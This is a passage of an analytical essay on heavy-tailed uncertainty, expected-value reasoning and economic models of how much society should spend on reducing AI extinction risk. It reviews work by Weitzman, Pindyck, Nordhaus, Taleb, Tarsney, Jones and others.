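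The model's conclusion also depends heavily on multiplying the scores. If the value of the future were the average of the same five scores, 62 per cent of futures would be mostly great, instead of 0.6 per cent. Moorhouse and MacAskill defend multiplication by arguing that a world of happy, free clones, or of many different kinds of happy engineered drones, could fall far short of ideal. Their argument is persuasive for some pairs of goods but less so for others, since a life with chronic pain but good friends and fulfilling work is surely not close to worthless.

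The result also depends on the five scores being independent. If one common cause, such as the wisdom of the people in charge, gave them all the same value, the mean would rise from 0.03 to 0.17, and 13 per cent of futures would score above 0.5. The number of scores also affects the result, since ten independent scores would give a mean of 0.001. The answer therefore depends partly on how finely the writer divides the subject, as it does with lists of problems that society must solve.

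### Value per unit of resources

Moorhouse and MacAskill have another argument that does not rely on this model. Suppose value is linear in resources, so that a good use of two galaxies is worth twice as much as the same use of one. A civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would then achieve about one part in 20 billion of what it could, because some 20 billion galaxies are within reach. The civilisation would also need to use those galaxies well. If the value of different uses of the same resources is heavy-tailed, the best use is far better than almost any other, and a society that picks a merely good one loses most of the possible value.

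Here the claim really is about a heavy tail. The evidence is mostly analogy with wealth, city sizes, scientific citations and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes, which are all very uneven. Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention a survey in which more than half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. If intensity followed a power law, that would imply an index of 1 or less. But nobody can check whether someone who says "twice as intense" means it literally, and intensity is not the same as value.

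They add that even someone who is unsure whether the distribution has a heavy tail should expect one. This is the argument from ignorance again, and it is mathematically correct. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a power law and a 90 per cent chance of something thinner, the power law eventually dominates the extreme values in the forecast, so the best future might be astonishingly good. But it does not follow that most uses of resources are probably far from the best, or that society will probably miss the best future. There is a 90 per cent chance that the thinner distribution is the true one, and in that case an ordinary good use may be nearly as good as any.

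### Moral views that are easier to satisfy

Someone could also reply that value is bounded. On this view, adding more good things eventually makes little difference, so a common-sense utopia might already have most of the value possible.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that few versions of this reply work. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is still roughly linear, because humanity controls such a small part of the universe. If the ceiling applies only to what humanity adds, the result depends on how the view combines good and bad. A view that puts separate limits on each can be extremely strict. Once humanity has filled the reachable universe, the good is close to its ceiling, but the bad in a single star system's worth of resources might cancel half of it.

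A view that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling is much easier to satisfy. They accept this but find the view strange, because it could count a universe with a million galaxies of suffering, a million of happiness and one extra happy solar system as mostly great.

The fact that only a few views are easy to satisfy does not show that those views are unlikely to be correct. The linear view also has strange results, such as ranking a 1-in-100,000 chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, above a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious. Anyone who is sure that the gamble would be a terrible choice has some evidence against the linear view, and so against part of the case for a narrow target.

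### Steering towards a narrow target

Even if only a few futures are nearly best, people might deliberately aim for one of them. Hardly any ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but there are many aeroplanes because people set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) examines two ways people might come to aim for a nearly best future.

According to the essay, people are unlikely to come to agree about what is good, even with help from AI advisers that reason about ethics better than any human. Objective moral truths, if they exist, may be so alien that people won't act on them, and if they don't exist, people who start from different values have little reason to end up with exactly the same ones. Greater wealth might leave more money for altruism once people have met their own needs, but billionaires currently give away only about 6 per cent of what their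 wealth could earn in a year.

Trade is more promising, because it does not require people to want the same things. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. The bargain is much harder if both groups want as many galaxies as they can get and disagree about what to do with them.

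Besides trading, a group could threaten to create things that another group hates, such as suffering, unless it gets its way. Carrying out even a few of these threats could destroy much of the future's value, according to views that give suffering great weight. If only a handful of people hold power when groups bargain, there may be nobody to represent the best moral view. Preventing a coup therefore matters for the quality of the future as well as for the freedom of people alive today.

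These possibilities led MacAskill to raise his estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from less than 1 per cent of what it could be to between 5 and 10 per cent. If humanity also has an 80 per cent chance of survival, adding one percentage point to that value is worth 8 to 16 times as much as adding one point to the chance of survival. That would favour work on fair institutions and moral reflection over work on preventing extinction, unless a point of value is many times harder to gain. So far, nobody has a reliable way to measure such a point.

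## What heavy tails do to cost-benefit reasoning

A cost-benefit analysis multiplies each possible loss by its probability and adds up the results. If the losses have a heavy enough tail, the total may be infinite or depend on where in the tail the analyst stops adding.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives a way to check whether a heavy tail matters for a decision. Suppose a planner must decide how far from a fault line people may build. Considering only earthquakes that happen about once a century, she chooses 100 metres. She then repeats the analysis with thousand-year earthquakes, ten-thousand-year earthquakes and so on. If the distance hardly changes, she can ignore the tail. If it rises for a while and then settles, the tail matters but the analysis still works. If it keeps rising to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres without ever settling, there is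 no best distance, a case Nordhaus calls strong tail dominance.

It can arise in a very simple forecast. Set present consumption at 1, and suppose that future consumption is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If relative risk aversion, η, is 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/c² to someone who consumes c. The expected value of an extra unit, counting only outcomes above a cut-off d, is

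∫ c⁻² dc from d to 1 = 1/d − 1.

| Lowest consumption counted | Share of outcomes counted | Expected value of an extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of today's | 90% | 9 |
| 1% of today's | 99% | 99 |
| 0.1% of today's | 99.9% | 999 |

Lowering the cut-off from 1 to 0.1 per cent adds fewer than one outcome in a hundred but multiplies the answer by ten. Although c is spread evenly, the factor by which people become poorer, 1/c, follows a power law with a tail index of 1.

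### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) showed that an ordinary bell curve leads to the same problem once forecasters account for their uncertainty about its width. He called this result the dismal theorem.

Let y be the logarithm of future consumption, so that c = e^y, and today's level is y = 0. An extra unit of consumption is then worth c^(−η) = e^(−ηy). If y follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, the expected value of an extra unit is

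exp(−ημ + η²s²/2).

This is finite for any known s, but it grows extremely fast. With η = 2 and μ = 0 it equals e^(2s²):

| Standard deviation s | Expected value of an extra unit |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 7.4 |
| 2 | About 3,000 |
| 3 | About 66 million |

Now suppose the forecaster has to estimate s from n past observations. Large values of s become less plausible as data accumulate, but never impossible. Their probability density falls roughly as 1/s^(n+k), where k reflects the strength of the forecaster's prior knowledge. The overall expected value is the average of e^(2s²) over all possible values of s. This average is infinite however many observations there are, because an exponential eventually outgrows any power.

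Statisticians would describe the same step as a change in the forecast. When s is unknown, the bell curve for y turns into a Student-t distribution, whose density is proportional to

[1 + (y − μ)² / (nv)]^(−(n+k)/2),

where v is the variance of the observations. Near the middle it looks almost exactly like a bell curve. Far out it falls only as a power of y, while the value of an extra unit rises exponentially as y becomes more negative.

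An infinite expected value means that a guaranteed extra unit of future consumption is worth any sacrifice today, up to everything we have. Discounting does not change this, because any positive fraction of infinity is still infinite. The result holds for any η above zero.

The infinity, however, comes from outcomes in which consumption is close to zero. With thirty observations, a standard deviation of 1 and η = 2, the product of probability and marginal utility begins its final climb only after consumption has fallen to a few millionths of today's level. For someone who now spends $10,000 a year, that is a few cents a year, far too little to survive on.

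### Capping the loss

Weitzman does not ask anyone to take the infinity literally. His own remedy is to choose a level of consumption, D, at which people die, and to let nothing be worse than that. He ties D to λ, the value of survival measured in years of consumption. When η = 2, the relation is

λ = 1/D − 1.

This is the same expression as in the even-spread example. Cutting off outcomes at 10, 1 or 0.1 per cent of present consumption amounts to valuing survival at 9, 99 or 999 years' consumption, and the answer just restates that value.

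For one person, Weitzman takes λ to be about 100. For the survival of civilisation it should presumably be much higher, but nobody knows how much. The choice matters a great deal. If a catastrophe has probability q, and η is still 2, society would give up a share

w = qλ / (1 + qλ)

of its consumption to remove the risk. With a catastrophe that has a 0.5 per cent chance of happening:

| Value of survival, in years of consumption | Willingness to pay |
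|---|---|
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

The middle row is Weitzman's own example. λ is measured in years of consumption, so each figure is a share of a single year's consumption. A society that could spread the cost over decades would give up much less each year. But the difficulty remains with the cap, because the result now depends on the value of civilisation instead of an arbitrary cut-off.

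### The economists' replies

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) agrees that the marginal utility of consumption should be very large when consumption is near zero, but thinks it makes no sense for it to be infinite. He shows that if marginal utility has an upper limit, a thin tail can justify more spending than a heavy one.

In his example, T degrees of warming reduce consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level. One forecast of T has a thin, exponential tail, and the other is a power law with an index of 4/3. Both give about a 10 per cent chance of more than 4.5 degrees. With no limit on marginal utility, the expected value of an extra unit is 13 under the first forecast and infinite under the second. But suppose marginal utility stops rising once warming reaches a certain point:

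| Warming at which marginal utility stops rising | Fall in consumption by then | Expected value, thin tail | Expected value, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 83% | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 91% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 94% | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 100°C | 99% | 13.0 | 63 |

The thin-tailed forecast gives the higher figure in the top row because it assigns a higher probability to moderately bad warming of about 1 to 4.5 degrees. The heavy-tailed forecast gives the higher figure only if there is still a lot left to lose when warming is extreme. Pindyck concludes that the whole distribution matters, along with the harm at each level of warming, and that we learn little from knowing only whether the tail is heavy.

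Nordhaus objects that unlimited marginal utility leads to absurd choices. Suppose an asteroid might hit the Earth and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. A society with the utility function in the theorem would pay this even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10²⁰. He also points out that an infinite expected loss does not by itself favour any policy. If no available measure could stop the worst asteroids, those asteroids should not affect the choice between measures, however much they add to the expected loss.

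His other reply uses data on falls in output per head over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The tail index is about 4.2 for falls of more than 15 per cent and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70 per cent, though the second estimate has a wide margin of error and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. He says that, with an index of 3, the theorem would apply only if η were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally find.

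That threshold appears to be a minor error in a draft. If the chance of consumption falling below c is proportional to c^α, expected marginal utility becomes infinite once η reaches α, so the threshold would be 3. For the worst collapses it would be 2.4, well inside the range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck gives for η. The record of national disasters is therefore less reassuring than Nordhaus suggests. The countries in that record could also trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it, which would not be possible in a global collapse.

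Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, answered his critics by giving up most of the mathematics. He writes that he cares much more about the basic idea than its mathematical form. The idea is that the risk from extreme outcomes depends on how quickly their probabilities fall compared with how quickly damage rises as outcomes become more extreme. He thinks standard models assume the result of this comparison in advance.

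Weitzman's first example is the best-known economic model of climate change, in which warming of 10 degrees reduces output by 19 per cent. If that happened in two centuries' time, after growth of 2 per cent a year, people would be 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. That is about the same as growth falling from 2 to 1.9 per cent a year, yet Weitzman thinks such warming would threaten civilisation. His second example is how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. A bell curve and a power law can both have a median of 3 degrees and a 15 per cent chance of more than 4.5. We cannot tell which is right from data in the middle of the distribution, but the chance of more than 10 degrees is about 1 in 1.4 million under the bell curve and 1 in 70 under the power law.

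The critics are right that the infinity is an artefact, but Weitzman's weaker claim still holds. When the answer depends on the tail, an analyst who leaves the tail out should have to explain why. This is a reason to do better analysis, but it doesn't justify any particular sacrifice. Weitzman lists about half a dozen other possible catastrophes, including pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems". If a society would give nearly everything to avert each of them, it cannot use its willingness to pay to decide which to address first.

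### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, would drop cost-benefit analysis altogether for some decisions. They call a loss "ruin" if nobody can recover from it, like a gambler who has lost all their money and must leave the table. A small chance of ruin may look acceptable once, but the same reasoning makes it look acceptable the next time too. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 each time, the total grows as follows:

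| Times the risk is taken | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

The average outcome of a gamble can be very high even when ruin is almost certain. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and repeatedly takes a bet that has a 99 per cent chance of increasing their wealth by 10 per cent and a 1 per cent chance of wiping it out. Each round raises expected wealth by 8.9 per cent. After 500 rounds, the gambler's expected fortune is about $3 billion billion, but they have a 99.3 per cent chance of having nothing. The average is so high because the 0.7 per cent of gamblers who avoid ruin have enormous fortunes.

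Taleb and colleagues add that ruin is permanent, so the harm is infinite, whereas the possible gains are "necessarily finite". Any real chance of ruin would then outweigh any benefit. They conclude that supporters of a technology that might cause irreversible global harm should have to show with near-certainty that it is safe. For other risks, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They would apply it to small amounts of nuclear power, because an accident does mostly local damage, but not to genetically modified crops, which can spread and interbreed with wild plants.

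The table assumes that people take the same risk repeatedly. A risk of 1 in 10,000 that society takes only once remains 1 in 10,000. Repeated risks need not add up to certainty if they shrink. If the first is 1 in 10,000 and each one after it is half the size of the last, the total never exceeds 2 in 10,000.

Taleb and colleagues reasonably answer that people can describe almost any risk as a one-off. Superintelligence may arrive only once, but companies could release many dangerous systems on the way to it, and other dangerous technologies could follow. A society should therefore judge the general policy it is adopting, not just the case in front of it. But this argument sets a limit above zero for each risk. A society that expects to face a hundred such decisions, and wants a 90 per cent chance of surviving them all, can accept a risk of about 0.1 per cent each time.

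Refusing a technology can also end in ruin. Suppose a new technology has a 2 per cent chance of destroying humanity but would protect it from other dangers that have a 3 per cent chance of destroying it. If ruin is infinitely bad, both choices have an infinite expected loss, so we can't choose between them by comparing expected losses. The sensible choice is presumably the one with the lower chance of ruin. But finding it requires estimates of both probabilities, and the precautionary principle was supposed to work without them. Weitzman raises the same difficulty when he asks how the bad tail of climate change compares with those of nuclear power and of deliberately cooling the planet.

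The claim that gains must be finite is also doubtful. If a harm is infinite because it lasts forever, then a benefit that lasts forever, such as permanent protection from extinction, should be infinite too.

People who share this concern about tails can still disagree about where it applies. Whether it applies to genetically modified crops, for example, depends on biology, which a theorem about ruin can't settle. Weitzman thinks these crops are extremely unlikely to cause a disaster, because countless mutations have already occurred in nature and engineered plants would probably compete badly in the wild. Taleb and colleagues reply to similar arguments that natural selection tests each change slowly and locally, while farmers plant an engineered crop across whole continents at once.

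The ruin argument is strongest as a warning against considering dangerous decisions one at a time. It does not show that society must refuse every technology that could destroy it.

### When the good tail is heavy too

Weitzman's forecast uses a Student-t distribution, which is symmetrical, so its good tail is as heavy as its bad one. In his calculation the good tail barely counts, because people who are already rich gain little from extra consumption. When η = 2, a person would gain only as much utility from unlimited wealth as they would lose if their consumption fell by half.

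But that applies to consumption per person. People who value the future by the number of good lives in it have no such reason to discount the good tail. If twice as many happy people are twice as good, both tails count in full, and the expected value may not exist.

Suppose a technology has a 1 in 4 chance of a gain of 2, a 1 in 8 chance of a gain of 4, a 1 in 16 chance of a gain of 8, and so on without end, with the same chances of losses of the same sizes. Each possible gain adds ½ to the expected value and each possible loss subtracts ½. If the analyst counts the first twenty gains and the first ten losses, the total is +5. With ten gains and twenty losses, it is −5. In this case the cut-offs determine whether the technology comes out as good or bad, as well as by how much.

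Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, lists several failures of the rule that people should always maximise expected value. One is that if an option has some chance of an infinitely good result and some chance of an infinitely bad one, the rule cannot compare it with anything, even doing nothing.

The good and bad tails of superintelligence don't necessarily cancel out, so society can't simply ignore both. For people who count future lives, extinction is bad mostly because it prevents a vast good future, so a heavier good tail makes extinction a greater loss. The good tail is a reason for care if society could still reach that future after waiting, but a reason to go ahead if waiting would lose the chance.

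### Tiny chances of vast value

Maximising expected value can also lead to troubling conclusions when all the values are finite. Tarsney's example uses Bostrom's estimate that civilisation might one day support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. Suppose the estimate has a 1 per cent chance of being right, and that a project would lower the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. The project would still save 10³⁰ lives on average. By that standard it is far better than saving a billion people for certain, even though it will almost surely achieve nothing.

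Tarsney thinks people can rationally choose the project but do not have to, and that a good theory of decisions should allow them to refuse.

It is harder than it looks to justify refusing a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. Suppose someone who can save a million lives for certain is offered a 99 per cent chance of saving ten million instead. The exchange seems worth making. Each later offer again multiplies the number of lives by ten and reduces the chance of success only slightly, to 99 per cent of what it was. But after 2,300 exchanges, the chance of saving anybody is about 1 in 11 billion.

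To avoid ending up there, they must at some point refuse an exchange because saving ten times as many lives does not make up for a 1 per cent reduction in the odds. If they want to refuse every gamble of this kind, they must do the same even when the prizes grow faster. Otherwise, they must say that each exchange is an improvement but the last option is worse than the first, and give up the idea that "better than" puts options in a consistent order.

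Placing a limit on value has the same effect as refusing, because once the prizes come close to the limit, making them larger adds almost nothing. A limit is reasonable for one person's consumption, which is where Pindyck uses it. It is harder to accept when the prize is other people's lives, since it implies that saving the last billion matters much less than saving the first.

### Stochastic dominance

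Tarsney's alternative starts from the principle, which almost everyone accepts, that people should never choose a stochastically dominated option. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching at least one. For example, a 60 per cent chance of winning $100 dominates a 50 per cent chance of winning it. Tarsney then considers whether people need any further rule.

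At first the principle looks too weak to be useful. For example, a coin toss that pays 3 or nothing has a higher expected value, 1.5, than a certain gain of 1. But the coin toss does not dominate the certain gain, because it gives only a 50% chance of gaining at least 1.

Tarsney points out that an option's own result is usually only a small part of what matters. Someone who cares about the total value in the world doesn't know how much value already exists, so they are choosing between that unknown amount plus 1 and that unknown amount plus the result of the coin toss.

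Take any target for the total, say 100. The coin toss does better than the certain gain if the background is between 97 and 99 and the coin wins, since only a gain of 3 reaches the target. It does worse if the background is between 99 and 100 and the coin loses. If the background is spread widely enough, it is more likely to fall between 97 and 99 than between 99 and 100, because the first range is twice as long. The same holds for every other target, so the coin toss now dominates the certain gain, and choosing it no longer depends on a person's attitude to risk.

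The result is different for a long shot, such as a one-in-a-million chance of gaining 10 million, which has an expected value of 10. It does worse than the certain gain whenever the background falls just short of the target and the long shot fails, as it nearly always does. It dominates the certain gain only if the background is spread so widely that no interval of length 1 contains more than about a millionth of the probability. With less uncertainty than that, people are free to accept or decline the long shot.

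The shape of the background uncertainty matters as well as its width. If it followed a bell curve, even the coin toss would fail to dominate, because it would be less likely to meet extremely low targets. The method works only if the tails fall no faster than exponentially. Uncertainty that makes expected values useless can therefore help dominance reasoning work.

Dominance can also rank some options that expected value cannot. If two options differ only in that one has a 2 per cent chance of ruin and the other a 3 per cent chance, the first dominates, even if ruin is infinitely bad.

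The method works only if the background is independent of the choice and its value adds to the value of the result. Someone deciding whether to risk human extinction cannot treat the future of humanity as background, because the decision is about that future. They would need to be very uncertain about something else, such as how much value exists elsewhere in the universe. People who care only about those now alive may not have enough background uncertainty for the method to help them much. The method also leaves many choices open, which is an advantage for long shots but less helpful to a government that has to set a budget.

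### Whether AI risk needs any of this

Weitzman and Nordhaus both mention AI among the remote dangers that might call for special treatment. Nordhaus lists "robotic enslavement" with asteroids as an exotic possibility. But many people who worry about AI do not think an AI catastrophe is remote. Carlsmith used a six-step argument to estimate its probability at about 5 per cent, and later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

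Ordinary expected value is enough when the chance of extinction is 5 per cent. With eight billion people alive, that is 400 million expected deaths. The calculation doesn't depend on a tail index, an infinite loss or the value of future generations. It also passes Nordhaus's test, because if only the deaths of people now alive count, no rarer outcome is worse than extinction, and looking further into the tail cannot change the total much.

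Uncertainty about the 5 per cent does not make the dismal theorem apply either. The theorem concerns a forecaster who is unsure of a standard deviation and so has to allow for ever larger losses. A single all-or-nothing loss has a fixed size, so only its average probability matters. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 or 9 per cent should act as though it were 5, because the expected toll is the same, though they may have a good reason to find out more before committing themselves.

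Pindyck reaches a similar conclusion about climate change. Insurance against a catastrophe can be worthwhile even without a heavy tail, as long as the catastrophe has a significant probability and the insurance lowers it enough. He thinks people who can reduce a "near-existential and not totally improbable threat" should do so without first settling a debate about utility functions.

The small effect of each contribution doesn't make safety work a gamble on tiny chances of vast value. A research team that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives, but it saves eight people on average, without counting 10⁵² future lives. If all safety work together lowers the risk from 5 to 4 per cent, society as a whole is paying for a substantial reduction in a substantial risk.

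Heavy tails matter more to people who think the danger is very small. If the chance of extinction is one in a million, the expected number of deaths among people now alive is 8,000. That would justify some spending on safety, but hardly a great collective sacrifice. Anyone arguing for such a sacrifice would have to count the immense number of people who might live later and explain why such a small chance of saving them should outweigh the needs of people alive today.

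## How much a society should pay to lower the risk

If the danger is a few per cent, a government can analyse it as it would a road crossing or a clean-air rule. It needs a price for a small reduction in the risk of death and an estimate of how much each dollar spent reduces that risk. Economists have plenty of evidence about the price, but very little about how much spending on AI safety reduces the risk.

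### The value of a statistical life

US agencies put a price on preventing one expected death, which economists call the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe two ways of estimating it. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to lower their risk of dying this year, often by 1 in 10,000. They can also observe what people spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, and how much extra employers must pay for dangerous work such as flying new planes. US agencies rely mainly on wages, while European ones tend to use surveys. In 2021 the US Department of Transportation used a figure of $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

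The $10 million that Jones uses is within this range, but he extrapolates from much smaller risks to get $100,000 per person for avoiding a 1 per cent risk. A worker who would give up $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk might not give up $100,000 to avoid a 1-in-100 risk, because the last dollars of a large sacrifice hurt more than the first.

Jones's pandemic benchmark is a loss of nearly 4 per cent of GDP against a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. That is low compared with an earlier model he built with two other economists, which implied that Americans would have paid 28 per cent of GDP to avoid a disease that killed 0.44 per cent of people. The comparison with the pandemic makes spending large sums on AI safety look less strange. However, people who stayed at home in 2020 were protecting themselves from a danger they could see, whereas someone who pays for AI safety gets the same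 protection as everyone who doesn't pay.

### A budget for safety

To turn willingness to pay into a budget, Jones assumes that society spends a fixed share of its income on safety for ten years and then faces a single risk of extinction. Without any spending, the risk is 1 per cent. Half of that risk can't be removed at any price. Spending a full year's GDP removes half of the rest, spending a second year's GDP removes half of what then remains, and so on. If society spends k years' GDP in total, the risk is therefore

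0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5ᵏ.

Jones sets η at 2, discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, and gives future generations no weight at all. The best budget in his model is then 15.8 per cent of GDP a year. Over ten years this comes to 1.58 years' GDP, and it lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. His other cases change one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
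|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk can be removed | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

When spending is more effective, the best budget can be smaller, because society needs less money to remove most of the removable risk. This happens when spending a year's GDP would remove 80 per cent of that risk.

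Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. For example, the initial risk ranged from 0 to 2 per cent, and the share of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all. The best budget averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of the simulations and zero in 33 per cent, mostly where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. When he allowed initial risks of up to 10 per cent, the average budget rose to 20.7 per cent of GDP.

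These budgets are hard to reconcile with the figures Jones starts from. With GDP at $85,000 per person, spending 15.8 per cent of it for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. Removing the entire risk would be worth only $100,000 per person, and this budget removes a third of it, which is worth about $33,000.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model treats the ten years as one period, so a year's GDP is a tenth of the period's income. But it sets the value of a life at 180 times the whole period's consumption, instead of 180 times one year's consumption. This makes safety look ten times as valuable as it should, compared with its cost. If the value and cost of safety are both measured in yearly terms, the first dollar spent in the main case buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best budget is zero.

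Correcting the units has the same effect as making the risk ten times smaller. With the correction, society should spend 15.8 per cent if the risk is 10 per cent, 8.3 per cent if it is 5 per cent, and nothing if it is below about 2.4 per cent. The simulations use the same uncorrected equation, so their average is also too high. Stanford GSB was still reporting that average, slightly more than 8 per cent, in January 2026.

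This result depends heavily on how effective the money is assumed to be, so it doesn't show that a 1 per cent risk justifies no spending. In Jones's main case, the first 1 per cent of a year's GDP, about $310 billion, lowers the risk of extinction by only 0.0035 percentage points. If the first few billion dollars lowered the risk by more per dollar, they might be well worth spending even though the next trillion was not.

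### How long to run a dangerous technology

A society can also reduce the risk by using less of the technology. The working paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) considers an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent for every year it runs, but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Society decides in advance how many years to run it. For simplicity, the model assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, and that the survivors' consumption then stays the same forever.

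Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v(c) < g,

where g is the yearly growth, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average consumption, so v starts at 6. With g at 10 per cent and δ at 1 per cent, society should stop when v reaches 10.

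How soon that happens depends on relative risk aversion. If today's consumption is 1, then

- v = 6 + ln c when η = 1,
- v = 7c − 1 when η = 2,
- v = 6.5c² − 0.5 when η = 3.

| η | Consumption when society stops, compared with today | Years of running the AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from further growth. When η is 2 or 3, this happens so quickly that society should stop within five years.

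The yearly risk matters just as much. If it is 2 per cent, the expected loss of life in the first year is worth 2% × 6 = 12 per cent of consumption, which is more than the 10 per cent growth gained. Society should then never start, even if η is 1. Doubling the risk changes the best running time from forty years to none, and nobody can estimate the danger of a future AI system to within a factor of two.

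The model also assumes that the economy stops growing without AI, which overstates the benefit of running the AI. An extension of Jones's model allows 2 per cent growth a year when the AI is off. In the case where this matters most, the best length of time to run it falls from 37 to 15 years.

### When AI also lengthens lives

Jones's fuller model treats the danger as a single gamble taken when society adopts AI. Growth rises from 2 to 10 per cent a year, and mortality may fall from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the tolerable risk, the highest probability of catastrophe at which going ahead still beats not going ahead:

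| η | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, half the mortality | Unlimited consumption, same mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When η is above 1, the utility from wealth has an upper limit, so even unlimited wealth justifies little risk. This limit doesn't apply to longer lives, because each extra year adds a full year of utility.

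A calculation that ignores consumption gives almost the same answer. Jones discounts the future by 1 per cent a year and adds the 1 per cent mortality rate, so a constant stream of well-being is worth 1/0.02 = 50 years of well-being today. Halving the mortality rate raises this to 1/0.015 ≈ 67 years. Exchanging 50 years for a chance of 67 breaks even when the risk of getting nothing is 25 per cent. Faster growth adds only a few percentage points to this break-even risk when η is 2 or 3.

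The discount rate is therefore very important. Giving the future more weight can make people accept either more risk or less, depending on what they expect AI to do. Jones's rate of 1 per cent already subtracts the birth rate, since he counts everyone who will be born. If he lowers it to −0.45 per cent, the same two streams are worth about 180 and 2,000 years, and the tolerable risk rises to 91 per cent. But if AI brings unlimited wealth without longer lives, the lower rate reduces the tolerable risk at η = 2 from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent.

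Part of the gain in Jones's calculation comes from having more people, because the population grows faster if births stay the same and fewer people die. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) considers a case where AI brings unlimited consumption and raises population growth from 1 to 2 per cent a year. The tolerable risk is then 52 per cent if twice as many people are twice as good, but it can be as low as 8 per cent if extra people add less and less value. Bostrom's threshold of 97 per cent relies on much longer lives for people who already exist, not on a larger population.

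### A planner who accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much more cautious answer. They imagine a planner who acts for all of humanity, with η at 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 per cent. AI would raise growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year, but might kill everyone as soon as it took over. The planner would go ahead only if the risk was below 0.28 per cent. (One passage gives 0.0028 per cent, which is a slip, since the calculated probability is 0.0028.)

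They also suppose that extinction is certain but delayed. The planner would then accept AI only if people had at least 196 years before extinction. This is nearly the same result in another form, because at a discount rate of 3 per cent, everything after year 196 makes up about 0.28 per cent of the value of the future.

Higher risk aversion can't explain why this planner is so much more cautious than Jones's, who accepts 4.9 per cent with η at 2. Most of the difference comes from the value of life. Jones chooses his utility function so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption, whatever η is. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at a subsistence minimum and measure consumption C as a multiple of it:

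u(C) = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η).

Their published results imply that C is about 47,000 today, as though a person could subsist on a dollar a year. At η = 2, this formula makes a year of life worth C − 1 years of consumption, or about 47,000. The last column below repeats their calculation with Jones's value of life:

| η | Tolerable risk, as published | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Tolerable risk if a year of life is worth 6 |
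|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

Valuing a year of life at 430 years of consumption makes it worth about $20 million to someone who consumes $47,000 a year. That is roughly eighty times Jones's figure of $250,000, which is based on what people pay for safety. A planner could reject that evidence and judge life to be worth far more, but ordinary risk aversion would not imply that judgement. With the usual value of a year of life, the tolerable risk at η = 1.5 rises from 0.28 per cent to 16 per cent, even before counting any gain in life expectancy.

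A lower discount rate can again raise or lower the tolerable risk, depending on η. If the planner's rate falls from 3 to 0.2 per cent, the tolerable risk rises from 45 to 88 per cent when η = 1, because the gains from growth are limitless and a patient planner gives more weight to the later ones. When η = 1.5, the tolerable risk falls from 0.28 to 0.08 per cent, because growth soon brings people close to the ceiling on utility, with or without AI, and extinction would deprive them of a long future there.

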